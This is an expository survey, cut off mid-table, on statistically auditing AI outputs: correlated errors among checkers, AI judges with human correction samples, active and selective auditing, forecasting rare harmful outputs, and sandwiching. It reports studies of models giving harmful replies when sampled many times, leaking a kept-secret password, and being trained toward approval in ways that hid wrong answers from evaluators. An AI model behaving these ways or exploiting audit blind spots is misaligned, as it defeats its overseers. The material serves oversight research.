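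For example, suppose 1 per cent of proposed proofs contain a subtle error that makes them look especially neat. Each checker has a 90 per cent chance of approving a flawed proof and an 80 per cent chance of approving a sound one. If at least 17 of 20 checkers must approve a proof, 2.1 per cent of the accepted proofs are wrong, and this rises to 7 per cent if at least 85 of 100 must approve. No threshold can bring the share below 1 per cent, because a wrong proof is at least as likely to pass as a sound one.

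Watts and Sokol found that their condition held in both tests, but each used a single prompt. In the mathematics test, six checkers reduced the failure rate from 62 to 15.6 per cent. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. Confirming their extrapolated failure rate of one in a trillion would take about three trillion answers without a failure. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at such low failure rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently.

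### Making the attempts more different

If two attempts use different methods, a question that is hard for one may be easy for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the Eckhardt–Lee model to this case and shows that using different methods lowers the chance that both attempts fail. If the two methods fail on a given question with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, the chance that both fail is the mean of θ₁ × θ₂ over all questions.

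In the example where a fifth of the questions are hard and an attempt at a hard question fails half of the time, two attempts by the same method fail together on 5 per cent of all questions. If a fifth of the questions are also hard for a second method, but the two sets of hard questions overlap only by chance, the two methods fail together on 1 per cent, the same as under independence. If the sets don't overlap at all, they never fail together. When one attempt is a proof by induction, a second attempt that computes small cases is therefore often more useful than another induction.

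Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish between leaving teams free to differ naturally and requiring them to use different tools or methods. They also describe *functional diversity*, as when an aircraft has instruments that estimate its speed from different physical principles. For AI reasoning, people can vary several things:

- **The model.** In the HuggingFace data, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. Pairs that shared neither still agreed far more than chance would predict, so changing the model helps only partly.
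- **The information.** In Watts and Sokol's mathematics test, a user's mistaken objection misled the first model. The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so that objection couldn't mislead them too. Replicators can likewise work from different textbooks or data, if the question allows it.
- **The question.** All replicators inherit a mistake in the wording. A second person can restate the problem from the original source, or ask about a slightly different case. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that reran the 1986 programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. Depending on the fault, the programs failed again between 0 and 99 per cent of the time.
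- **The kind of replicator.** A human team doesn't share a model's weights, though it may have learned from the same books.

Separation also has a drawback. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps prevent mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, a blind replicator who can't ask what an ambiguous question means may waste an attempt. Someone outside both teams should therefore answer such queries and send the answers to everyone, as Knight and Leveson did when a query exposed a flaw in their specification.

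Human replication adds less the more often people and AI systems make the same mistakes. Kim and Goel's figures compare models with one another, so they don't measure this overlap. A human replicator is unlikely to repeat the distinctively non-human mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect from AI systems. Errors that AI systems learned from human writing are a greater danger, because a person may make them too. Researchers first used error consistency to compare image classifiers with people, and the same calculation would work for human and AI answers to mathematical questions.

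### Estimating the overlap

The direct method is to give both parties questions with known answers and count the outcomes. Suppose they attempt 400 questions. Both are right on 340, exactly one is right on 40, and both are wrong on 20, with the same wrong answer on 12. If each party made 40 errors, we would expect only four joint errors under independence, so the 20 are clear evidence of correlation. Of the 352 answers on which the parties agree, 12 are wrong, an error rate of 3.4 per cent with an upper bound of about 5.5 per cent.

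The test questions need to be as hard as the real ones, because variation in difficulty is one of the main causes of shared errors. If the test contains only routine exercises, the parties may never fail together on it but often fail together on research problems. The test also has to be much larger when errors are rare. Two systems that each err on 2.5 per cent of questions and share half of their errors would both be wrong on only about five questions out of 400.

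The experts can avoid the problem of difficulty by drawing a random sample from the real agreements. Suppose they use 250 of their 300 readings to reconcile all the disagreements and the other 50 to check agreed proofs. If they find no errors, the upper bound for the agreed proofs is still 5.8 per cent. They could instead reconcile a random 100 of the disagreements and read 200 agreed proofs. That would lower the bound to 1.5 per cent, but it would leave about 75 of the original's wrong verdicts uncorrected among the other 150 disagreements. As in any audit, the experts have to divide both bounds by their sensitivity.

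## Can AI judges take over most of the auditing?

Expert time limits every method so far. An AI judge can score all 10,000 proofs, and experts could use their 300 readings to measure and correct its mistakes. In practice, such a judge is much better at finding wrong proofs than at making the estimated error rate more precise.

An AI judge might flag 80 per cent of wrong proofs and 3 per cent of sound ones. If 200 of the 10,000 proofs are wrong, it would flag 160 of those and 294 sound ones. Counting all 454 flagged proofs as wrong would give an estimated error rate of 4.5 per cent, more than twice the true rate of 2 per cent.

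### Why the judge's verdicts are not enough

The same 454 flags are compatible with very different error rates. If the judge caught only 20 per cent of wrong proofs, with the same rate of false alarms, about 900 proofs would be wrong. If all the flags were false alarms, there might be no wrong proofs. A calculation that uses only the verdicts gives the same answer in each case, so it must be badly wrong in at least one. To tell the cases apart, auditors need reference answers for some of the proofs, or an assumption about the judge, such as the independence that Dawid and Skene's method requires.

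A judge that usually agrees with experts can still give a misleading error rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with the truth on 98 per cent of outputs, its estimate of the error rate can still be off by up to two percentage points in either direction. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, its estimate could be anything from zero to 4 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two systems is riskier than scoring one, because a correction that suits one system may not suit the other.

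*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a formal version of the argument about indistinguishable cases. The theorem concerns *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Any estimate of calibration error made without reference answers can be off by at least half of the full scale, however capable the judge is and however many outputs it scores. The proof compares a case where confidence matches accuracy exactly with one where they differ by 100 percentage points, and the two look identical without reference answers.

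This is a worst-case result. Accuracy can exceed confidence by 100 points only if a model always states zero confidence and is always right, which auditors with any experience of the model can usually rule out. Self-reports can still be informative, though they come without a guarantee. In Wang's own data, stated confidence tracked accuracy for all three models tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Wang's conclusion that self-reported hallucination rates contain no information therefore goes too far.

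The paper is an April 2026 preprint by a single independent author, Wang, who also claims that better models are harder to audit. That applies mainly to calibration. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at about 2.8 percentage points for calibration and 0.6 for accuracy. The sampling error of an error rate shrinks as a system improves, although it grows relative to the rate.

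Where a theorem has a faithful formalisation, a successful check in Lean can supply the reference answer without a human label.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

For everything else, auditors can combine the judge's verdicts with human checks of a random sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general framework for this. For an average, such as an error rate, it reduces to what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

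Let *J* be 1 if the judge calls a proof wrong and 0 if it passes it, and let *H* be the experts' verdict on the same scale. For each proof, *H* = *J* + (*H* − *J*). Averaging over the whole file gives

true error rate = average of *J* + average of (*H* − *J*).

The judge has scored every proof, so auditors know the first average exactly. They estimate the second from the *n* proofs in the human sample:

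estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *J* (all *N* proofs) + (1/*n*) × Σ (*H* − *J*) (the *n* sampled proofs).

The sample is random, so the second term is right on average and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. But the estimate treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so it leaves out any errors they miss.

Suppose first that the system is weaker and gets 1,000 of the 10,000 proofs wrong. The judge flags 800 of the wrong proofs and 270 sound ones, or 10.7 per cent of all the proofs. In a random sample of 300, the experts find six wrong proofs that the judge passed and eight sound ones that it flagged. The average difference is (6 − 8)/300, or −0.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10.0 per cent.

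The benefit shows in the variance. Without the judge, the variance of a single verdict is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the standard error for 300 readings is √(0.09/300), or 1.73 points. With the judge, only the differences vary. They equal +1 for the 2 per cent of proofs with missed errors, −1 for the 2.7 per cent with false alarms, and 0 for the rest. Their variance is

0.020 + 0.027 − 0.007² = 0.047,

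which gives a standard error of 1.25 points. The experts would need about 575 readings to do as well without the judge.

If the system improves until only 2 per cent of its proofs are wrong, while the judge stays the same, missed errors fall to 0.4 per cent of the file, but false alarms rise slightly to 2.9 per cent. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then 1.04 points, compared with 0.81 for the experts alone. The correction now makes the estimate less precise, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove.

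*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Auditors multiply *J* by a number λ in both terms. When the file is much larger than the sample, the best λ is the covariance of *H* and *J* divided by the variance of *J*. In the example, this is 0.73 for the weaker system and 0.35 for the better one. With these weights, 300 readings give the same precision as about 680 readings without the judge for the weaker system, and about 410 for the better one.

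In practice, auditors have to estimate λ from the sample, which would contain only about six wrong proofs at a 2 per cent error rate, so some of the gain may disappear.

### The limit for a judge no better than the system

Dorner and colleagues prove how much any such correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the judge can multiply the value of the human sample by at most

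1 / (1 − ρ²).

If the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge then reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many outputs it scores.

For a file with 200 wrong proofs, the best judge of this kind would flag all 200, along with 200 sound ones. Like the system, it would be right 98 per cent of the time, but half of its flags would be false. The limit would then be a factor of 1.96, so 300 readings would be worth at most 588. If half of the judge's 200 mistakes were missed errors and half were false alarms, the 300 readings would be worth at most 395.

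The limit of two holds under these conditions:

- The judge is right at least half of the time, but no more often than the system.
- The experts choose their sample uniformly at random.
- The estimate is unbiased and makes no use of how the judge's mistakes vary from question to question.
- The verdicts are yes-or-no. When the judge gives probabilities instead, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered estimates.

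A more accurate judge can reduce the amount of auditing further. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could reduce auditing by up to a factor of four. A judge is most likely to be more accurate than the system where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and less likely to be when the system is among the newest and strongest. If the judge also resembles the system, it will tend to miss the same errors.

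In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two in almost every case. With yes-or-no verdicts, the exception was a leading model of the time judging the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to judges of any generation.

Choi and colleagues tested an alternative to correcting the judge on a random sample. Auditors use human labels to measure how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then adjust its overall acceptance rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven. The method needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit for only 6 of the 56 pairs. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging the small model Llama-3.1-8B, a direct audit would have needed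 1.45 times as many labels. On MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, the method saved no labels for any pair.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how much human labelling it would save. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Since 80.5 per cent of those answers were correct, a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

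These results understate how useful judges are, because measuring a judge on separate sets of right and wrong answers discards the information a random sample gives about the error rate. For the example judge and the better system, 300 labels used this way would be only as informative as 114 random readings, compared with 410 for a correction at the best weight. The comparison also favors the judge in one way, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge on.

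### Sending experts to the doubtful cases

Auditors can get more from the judge by using it to decide which proofs the experts read. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each proof its own probability π of being read, which is higher when the judge is less certain. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each observed difference by that probability, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does:

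estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × [Σ *J* (all proofs) + Σ (*H* − *J*)/π (proofs read)].

The judge's confidence can be quite wrong without biasing the result, as long as every proof whose verdict might be mistaken has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for audit.

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) describes the ideal rule, which makes π proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on proofs of that kind. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong. Auditors have to estimate that chance from the judge's stated confidence or from earlier work.

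The simplest way to do this is to sort the proofs by the judge's verdict and have experts read a stratified sample from the two groups. The judge flagged 454 proofs, of which 160 are wrong, and passed 9,546, of which 40 are wrong. The table compares this method with the others, using 300 readings for each.

| Use of the judge (2% of proofs wrong) | Standard error | Equivalent random readings |
|---|---|---|
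| None | 0.81 points | 300 |
| Correction at full weight | 1.04 | 180 |
| Correction at the best weight | 0.69 | 410 |
| Sorting, groups sampled in proportion to size | 0.69 | 410 |
| Sorting, 78 flagged and 222 passed proofs | 0.48 | 846 |
| Sorting, 280 flagged and 20 passed proofs | 1.38 | 102 |

The split of 78 and 222 is the best one for this judge. It multiplies the value of the human readings by

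1 / [√(*sf*) + √((1 − *s*)(1 − *f*))]²,

where *s* is the share of wrong proofs that the judge flags and *f* is the share of sound ones. This comes to 2.8 whatever the error rate. It can exceed the limit of two because the experts no longer sample uniformly.

In the last row, the auditors trust the judge too much and read only 20 of the proofs it passed. Each of those 20 represents 477 others, so finding one error that the judge missed raises the estimate by almost five percentage points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes a more cautious version of active sampling because poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy.

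Zrnic and Candès report that active sampling can save over 80 per cent of the labels that classical methods need. Their data come from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, so the figure does not show what an AI judge would save on difficult proofs.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on human judgments of AI outputs. The researchers sorted outputs into ten groups by the judge's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human verdicts. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent, because sorting and correction use much of the same information. As the table shows, they do equally well for a yes-or-no judge at the best weight.

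More elaborate methods were not reliably better. A robust active method beat uniform sampling for 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but beat simple sorting for only four. When a pilot sample guided the later readings on these systems, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups. In their main tests of that method, people labelled a quarter of the outputs, so the results may differ for an audit that reads 300 of 10,000 outputs.

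### Deciding which outputs to accept

A judge is much more useful for deciding which proofs to accept. If the experts had time to read all 454 flagged proofs, they would find 160 of the 200 wrong ones. If they read 454 proofs chosen at random instead, they would find about nine. Only 0.4 per cent of the passed proofs would be wrong, although the experts could not learn this from the flagged proofs alone.

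*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting the share of errors that escape auditing when outputs arrive one after another. With a limit of 10 per cent, for example, purely random auditing would have to cover 90 per cent of all outputs.

1. **Compare.** Each output comes with a confidence score. If the score is below the current threshold, an expert audits the output.
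2. **Spot-check.** An output above the threshold still has a small chance γ of an audit.
3. **Adjust.** If a spot-check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so more outputs go to the expert. If an audit below the threshold finds one, the threshold falls slightly.

For example, with a 10 per cent target, a 5 per cent spot-check probability and a step size η of 0.05, an error found by a spot-check raises the threshold by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.005. The rise is much larger because each spot-checked error represents about 20 errors among the confident outputs.

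Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected number of escaped errors, as a share of all expected errors, differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / expected number of errors.

This requires no assumptions about the outputs or the confidence scores, and it holds even if an adversary chooses both in response to earlier audits. But it assumes that the expert is always right, and it is weak when errors are rare. With the settings above, the possible deviation is 40 divided by the number of errors, which is two percentage points for 2,000 errors and 20 for 200. With 200 errors, as many as 30 per cent of them might go undetected.

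The method did well in tests where errors were common. In one, GPT-5.4 voted eight times on whether each chatbot reply in two collections was safe, and human labels supplied the correct answer. Between 21 and 30 per cent of the replies were unsafe. The share of errors that went undetected was close to the target on one collection. On the other, which includes prompts designed to fool automated judges, it was slightly above the target for two of the three versions tested. All three versions needed fewer audits than random auditing. In another experiment, on interview transcripts, a stronger AI model replaced the human expert, so it doesn't show how well the method works with human auditors.

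Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider the opposite situation, in which most candidate proofs are wrong and experts want to find the few that are right. Rejecting a valid proof could lose a discovery, so the screen may reject only a small share of valid proofs. Within that limit, it should remove as many invalid proofs as possible.

The OSVerify system splits proof checking between two AI components. One divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. The other checks whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. This division makes sense because checking a specific objection is easier than searching a whole proof for mistakes.

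The number of proofs that experts have to read for each valid one they find is

1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *r*) / [*v*(1 − *m*)],

where *v* is the share of candidates that are valid, *r* the share of invalid ones that the screen rejects, and *m* the share of valid ones that it loses. Suppose 2 per cent of candidates are valid and the screen loses 5 per cent of these. The rejection rates below come from competition problems, with the open model gpt-oss-120b doing the screening.

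| Screening method | Invalid proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid one |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole proof | 38% | 33 |
| OSVerify | 70% | 16 |
| OSVerify with extra training for the checker | 90% | 6 |

On research-level problems the rejection rates were lower, at 36, 58 and 62 per cent. Across the benchmarks, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid proofs that experts would have to read by an average of 46 per cent compared with repeated votes, or 57 per cent with the extra training. Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models. They set each screen's threshold using test problems with known answers, so on new problems a screen might reject more valid proofs than intended.

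An AI judge can be good at screening without providing an error rate. OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Inferring anything about a larger body of work would require knowing how the 11 papers were chosen and how serious the mistakes were.

### Checking what the judge passed

Counting the false alarms among the items a judge flagged is the easiest way to check it, but can be misleading because it doesn't show what the judge missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a small language model that labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. When it called a job remote, it was almost always right. But it missed 55 per cent of the remote jobs, and these tended to be better paid than the ones it caught. As a result, the pay advantage of remote jobs appeared to be about 9 per cent instead of 15.

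More labels from the same model would not have helped. In 200 simulated repetitions at full size, the ordinary 95 per cent interval never contained the true value, because a large sample gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. Farahat corrected the result by randomly auditing both flagged and unflagged advertisements, with the salaries hidden from readers. The study covers only one dataset. An AI assistant did the first reading of the audited records, though Farahat made or reviewed every final decision.

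An audit of proofs needs the same two-sided design, with most of the effort going into the proofs that the judge passed. If the experts use all 300 readings on a random sample of these and find no errors, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the judge missed at most about 95 wrong proofs. A random audit of the same size without a judge, if it also finds no errors, gives almost the same limit of 97 wrong proofs in the whole file. If the experts use half of their readings on flagged proofs, the limit on missed errors rises to about 190.

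## Does a sample speak for what was not sampled?

A random audit supports a conclusion about the file the sample came from. People who commission an audit usually also want to know whether the file contains a disastrous error too rare to turn up in the sample, whether the outputs nobody can check are as good as the ones experts checked, and whether the system will do equally well next month.

### Failures too rare to appear

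To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, auditors must check 29,956 proofs and find no errors, since that is the smallest *n* for which (1 − 0.0001)^*n* falls below 0.05. A specialist who reads one proof a day, 220 working days a year, would need about 136 years. If auditors recognise only half of the errors, the required sample doubles. In a file of 10,000 proofs, the same failure rate means one bad proof, and auditors would have to read 9,500 proofs to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing it.

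Very rare failures matter when people use a system far more often than they test it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million prompts and makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test on a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts from real users would include it about a hundred times.

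Auditing one output per question can also miss rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Two of the models each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when the researchers took a single reply per request, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, one of these models gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and the other to 64 per cent. An audit of a fixed file covers only the outputs in that file, so a system that passes might still fail on the same questions if someone ran it again.

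### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail audit records the same result for a query that came close to failing and one that passed easily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish the two by giving each query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. One query may have a chance of one in a million and another one in 10,000, even though neither produces a failure during the test.

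The highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries, and Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way. In a made-up example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the figures continue as follows.

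| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

No query in the test came close to failing, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail about one time in 60.

To make such a forecast from real data, the researchers turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

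ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

They then assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is then

−(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three types of distribution, and the method assumes the Gumbel type.

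Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the method.

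They also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one reply out of many will be harmful. This can be high even when no single query is dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the aggregate risk is about 63 per cent.

The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have required running billions of queries. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source.

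### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight out to the scale of deployment and that the test includes the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores. If a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the line reflects only the ordinary queries, and the forecast may be much too low.

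They checked the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 prompts from the same set, only about eight times as many.

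This is stronger evidence about safety than the average accuracy in the 2025 study, because an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake and it occurred for every model here. But it covers only one collection of prompts and one narrow behaviour, so it doesn't show how often forecasts fail elsewhere. Some of the error is also unavoidable, because the ten highest scores in a small test depend partly on luck even if the line is perfectly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, with the usual way of fitting the line, this luck tends to make the forecast too high, so the low forecasts must have come from the shape of the tail or from missing kinds of prompt.

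Their remedy is to train the model until its failures are easier to forecast. During training they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of forecasts on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Training against a measurement can improve the score without improving the behaviour it stands for, so the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained one in none.

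Applying any of this to proofs would require a graded score for each problem. Auditors could get one by running the system on the same problem hundreds of times and counting the wrong answers, but only where a computer can recognise a wrong answer. If a specialist has to read the proofs, producing the scores would take more work than the audit they were meant to replace.

### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

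Another approach is to study how the model works. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early test of this at the Alignment Research Center. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of random text. They tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next *token*, a word or fragment of a word. They measured the tokens' true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model about four billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so the token would almost never have appeared in a simple sample.

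They compared two kinds of method.

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, samples mostly from those, and gives each result a smaller weight to make up for the extra attention. It is the same correction that auditors use when they sample some proofs more heavily than others.
- **Activation extrapolation** never needs to find an input that produces the token. The best version records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated, and treats the parts as independent. Every first part can then be combined with every second part, so 65,536 real states give more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

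Importance sampling did best, followed by the internal method and then simple sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the internal method because importance sampling relies on a search that can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would find nothing, but someone who knows that the function behaves like a random one can immediately estimate the probability of any output.

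The test was very unlike the failures people worry about. The texts were random strings, the behaviour was a single token, and a developer who feared a particular token could block it. Wu and Hilton suggest that researchers could define a more realistic failure by using another model to check, for example, whether a program contains bugs. The estimate would then be the probability that this second model flags a bug, so the second model's mistakes would affect the estimate.

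Later researchers have improved both kinds of method. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies from ordinary chatbots. They sampled from a copy of a model altered to give harmful answers more often, then reweighted the results to estimate how often the original would give them. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also used the results to predict average and worst-case harm on untested queries. However, small changes in wording could shift a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk of a rephrased version.

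Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with how Wu and Hilton's 2024 study compared methods. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, which the scoring formula could not handle. Wu and Hilton had therefore used the true probabilities, which a real user would not have, to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that accepts zeros and lets people decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

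They also tried a new internal method that reaches a rare event in stages. If one in ten of the remaining states passes the threshold at each stage, nine stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. When underestimates and overestimates counted equally, this method beat the older internal one on two of the three small models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to estimate too high, so it may be the better choice for a high-stakes decision.

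*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Alignment Research Center that makes estimates without running the network. It starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the network transforms it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. In the centre's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers compare this work to the base case of a proof by induction and expect the next step, to trained networks, to be much more difficult.

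*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how much more difficult this is. The researchers would consider it "a major research breakthrough" just to match sampling on most of the larger networks, including one with only 432 parameters. Current language models have billions. ARC also expects that reading a finished network may never be enough, because its structure could in principle be impossible to recover. It therefore plans to record the structure as training adds it.

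Knowing what produces a rare output can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output requires three independent conditions to hold at once. Estimating its probability by sampling outputs directly would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply, which takes about three million. This works only if the conditions are independent. If each condition holds one time in a million but all three have the same cause, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate of one in 10^18 is too low by a factor of a trillion.

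### Questions nobody can check

If the sampling frame contains only checkable work, the estimate does not cover the rest. Suppose experts can check 7,000 of the 10,000 outputs. They draw 300 at random from the 7,000 and find no errors, so at most about 70 of the 7,000 are wrong. The other 3,000 could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate for all 10,000 could be anything from zero to about 31 per cent.

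Narrowing that range requires some link between the outputs experts can check and the ones they can't. Researchers have proposed several, and each uses a substitute for the missing reference answers.

**Expert answers are treated as correct.** In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design now called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers with the system's help but without consulting the experts, and the researchers then check their answers against the experts' verdicts. The non-experts face the situation that everyone will face once AI systems outperform experts. In an early trial in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable chatbot to consult while answering exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. People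 using the chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it.

Later experiments with the same logic have been less encouraging. After the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, non-experts were only slightly more accurate than chance. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win approval made evaluators worse at catching its wrong answers. A checking method that works on one model may therefore fail on its successor.

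Sandwiching measures whether a method can bring non-experts up to the experts' level. Even a perfect result would not test the assumption that the same method would bring experts up to the truth. If the experts share a mistaken belief, as physicists did about the aether, a method that leads non-experts to the same belief gets a perfect score.

Some outputs become easier to check with time. A forecast comes true or doesn't, a program works or breaks, and a conjecture may get a proof or a counterexample. Auditors can record the system's answers now and score them later, but right and wrong answers may take different amounts of time to settle.

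Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and 100 are false. Within a year, someone refutes 30 of the false claims and confirms 90 of the 900 true ones. Among the 120 settled claims, the error rate is 25 per cent, two and a half times the actual rate of 10 per cent. If false claims took longer to settle than true ones, this figure would be too low instead. Without an assumption about the 880 open claims, auditors know only that between 3 and 91 per cent of all the claims are false.

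Auditors can reduce the bias by drawing a random sample of claims at the start and putting extra effort into settling every one, but they remove it only if they settle them all. After ten years, people may still disagree about whether a research programme rests on a sound idea, and a decision about whether to release a potentially dangerous system can't wait that long.

**The answer is newer than the model's training data.** Auditors can also test a system on a question that researchers answered after the system's *training cutoff*, the date of the latest material in its training data. As with the unpublished papers in the Kirgis study, the system can't have memorised the finding, and auditors don't have to wait for it. The system must not have access to anything that reveals the result during the test.

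Few such studies are available for any one model, because a new version with a later cutoff makes older studies unusable. If 40 suitable studies exist and the system gets all 40 right, the upper bound on its error rate is still 7.2 per cent. The published answers may also be wrong, so a disagreement needs the same reconciliation as any other failed replication. All 40 studies also address questions that people managed to answer, unlike the questions for which people will most need the system.

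### Extending a curve of errors over difficulty

Auditors could sort checkable problems by difficulty, measure the error rate at each level, and extend the trend to problems too hard for them to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure performance on such problems directly, and this would be one way to predict it.

Suppose the error rates at the first three levels are 1, 2 and 4 per cent, and nobody can check levels 4 and 5. Every curve below passes exactly through the three measured points.

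| Curve | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
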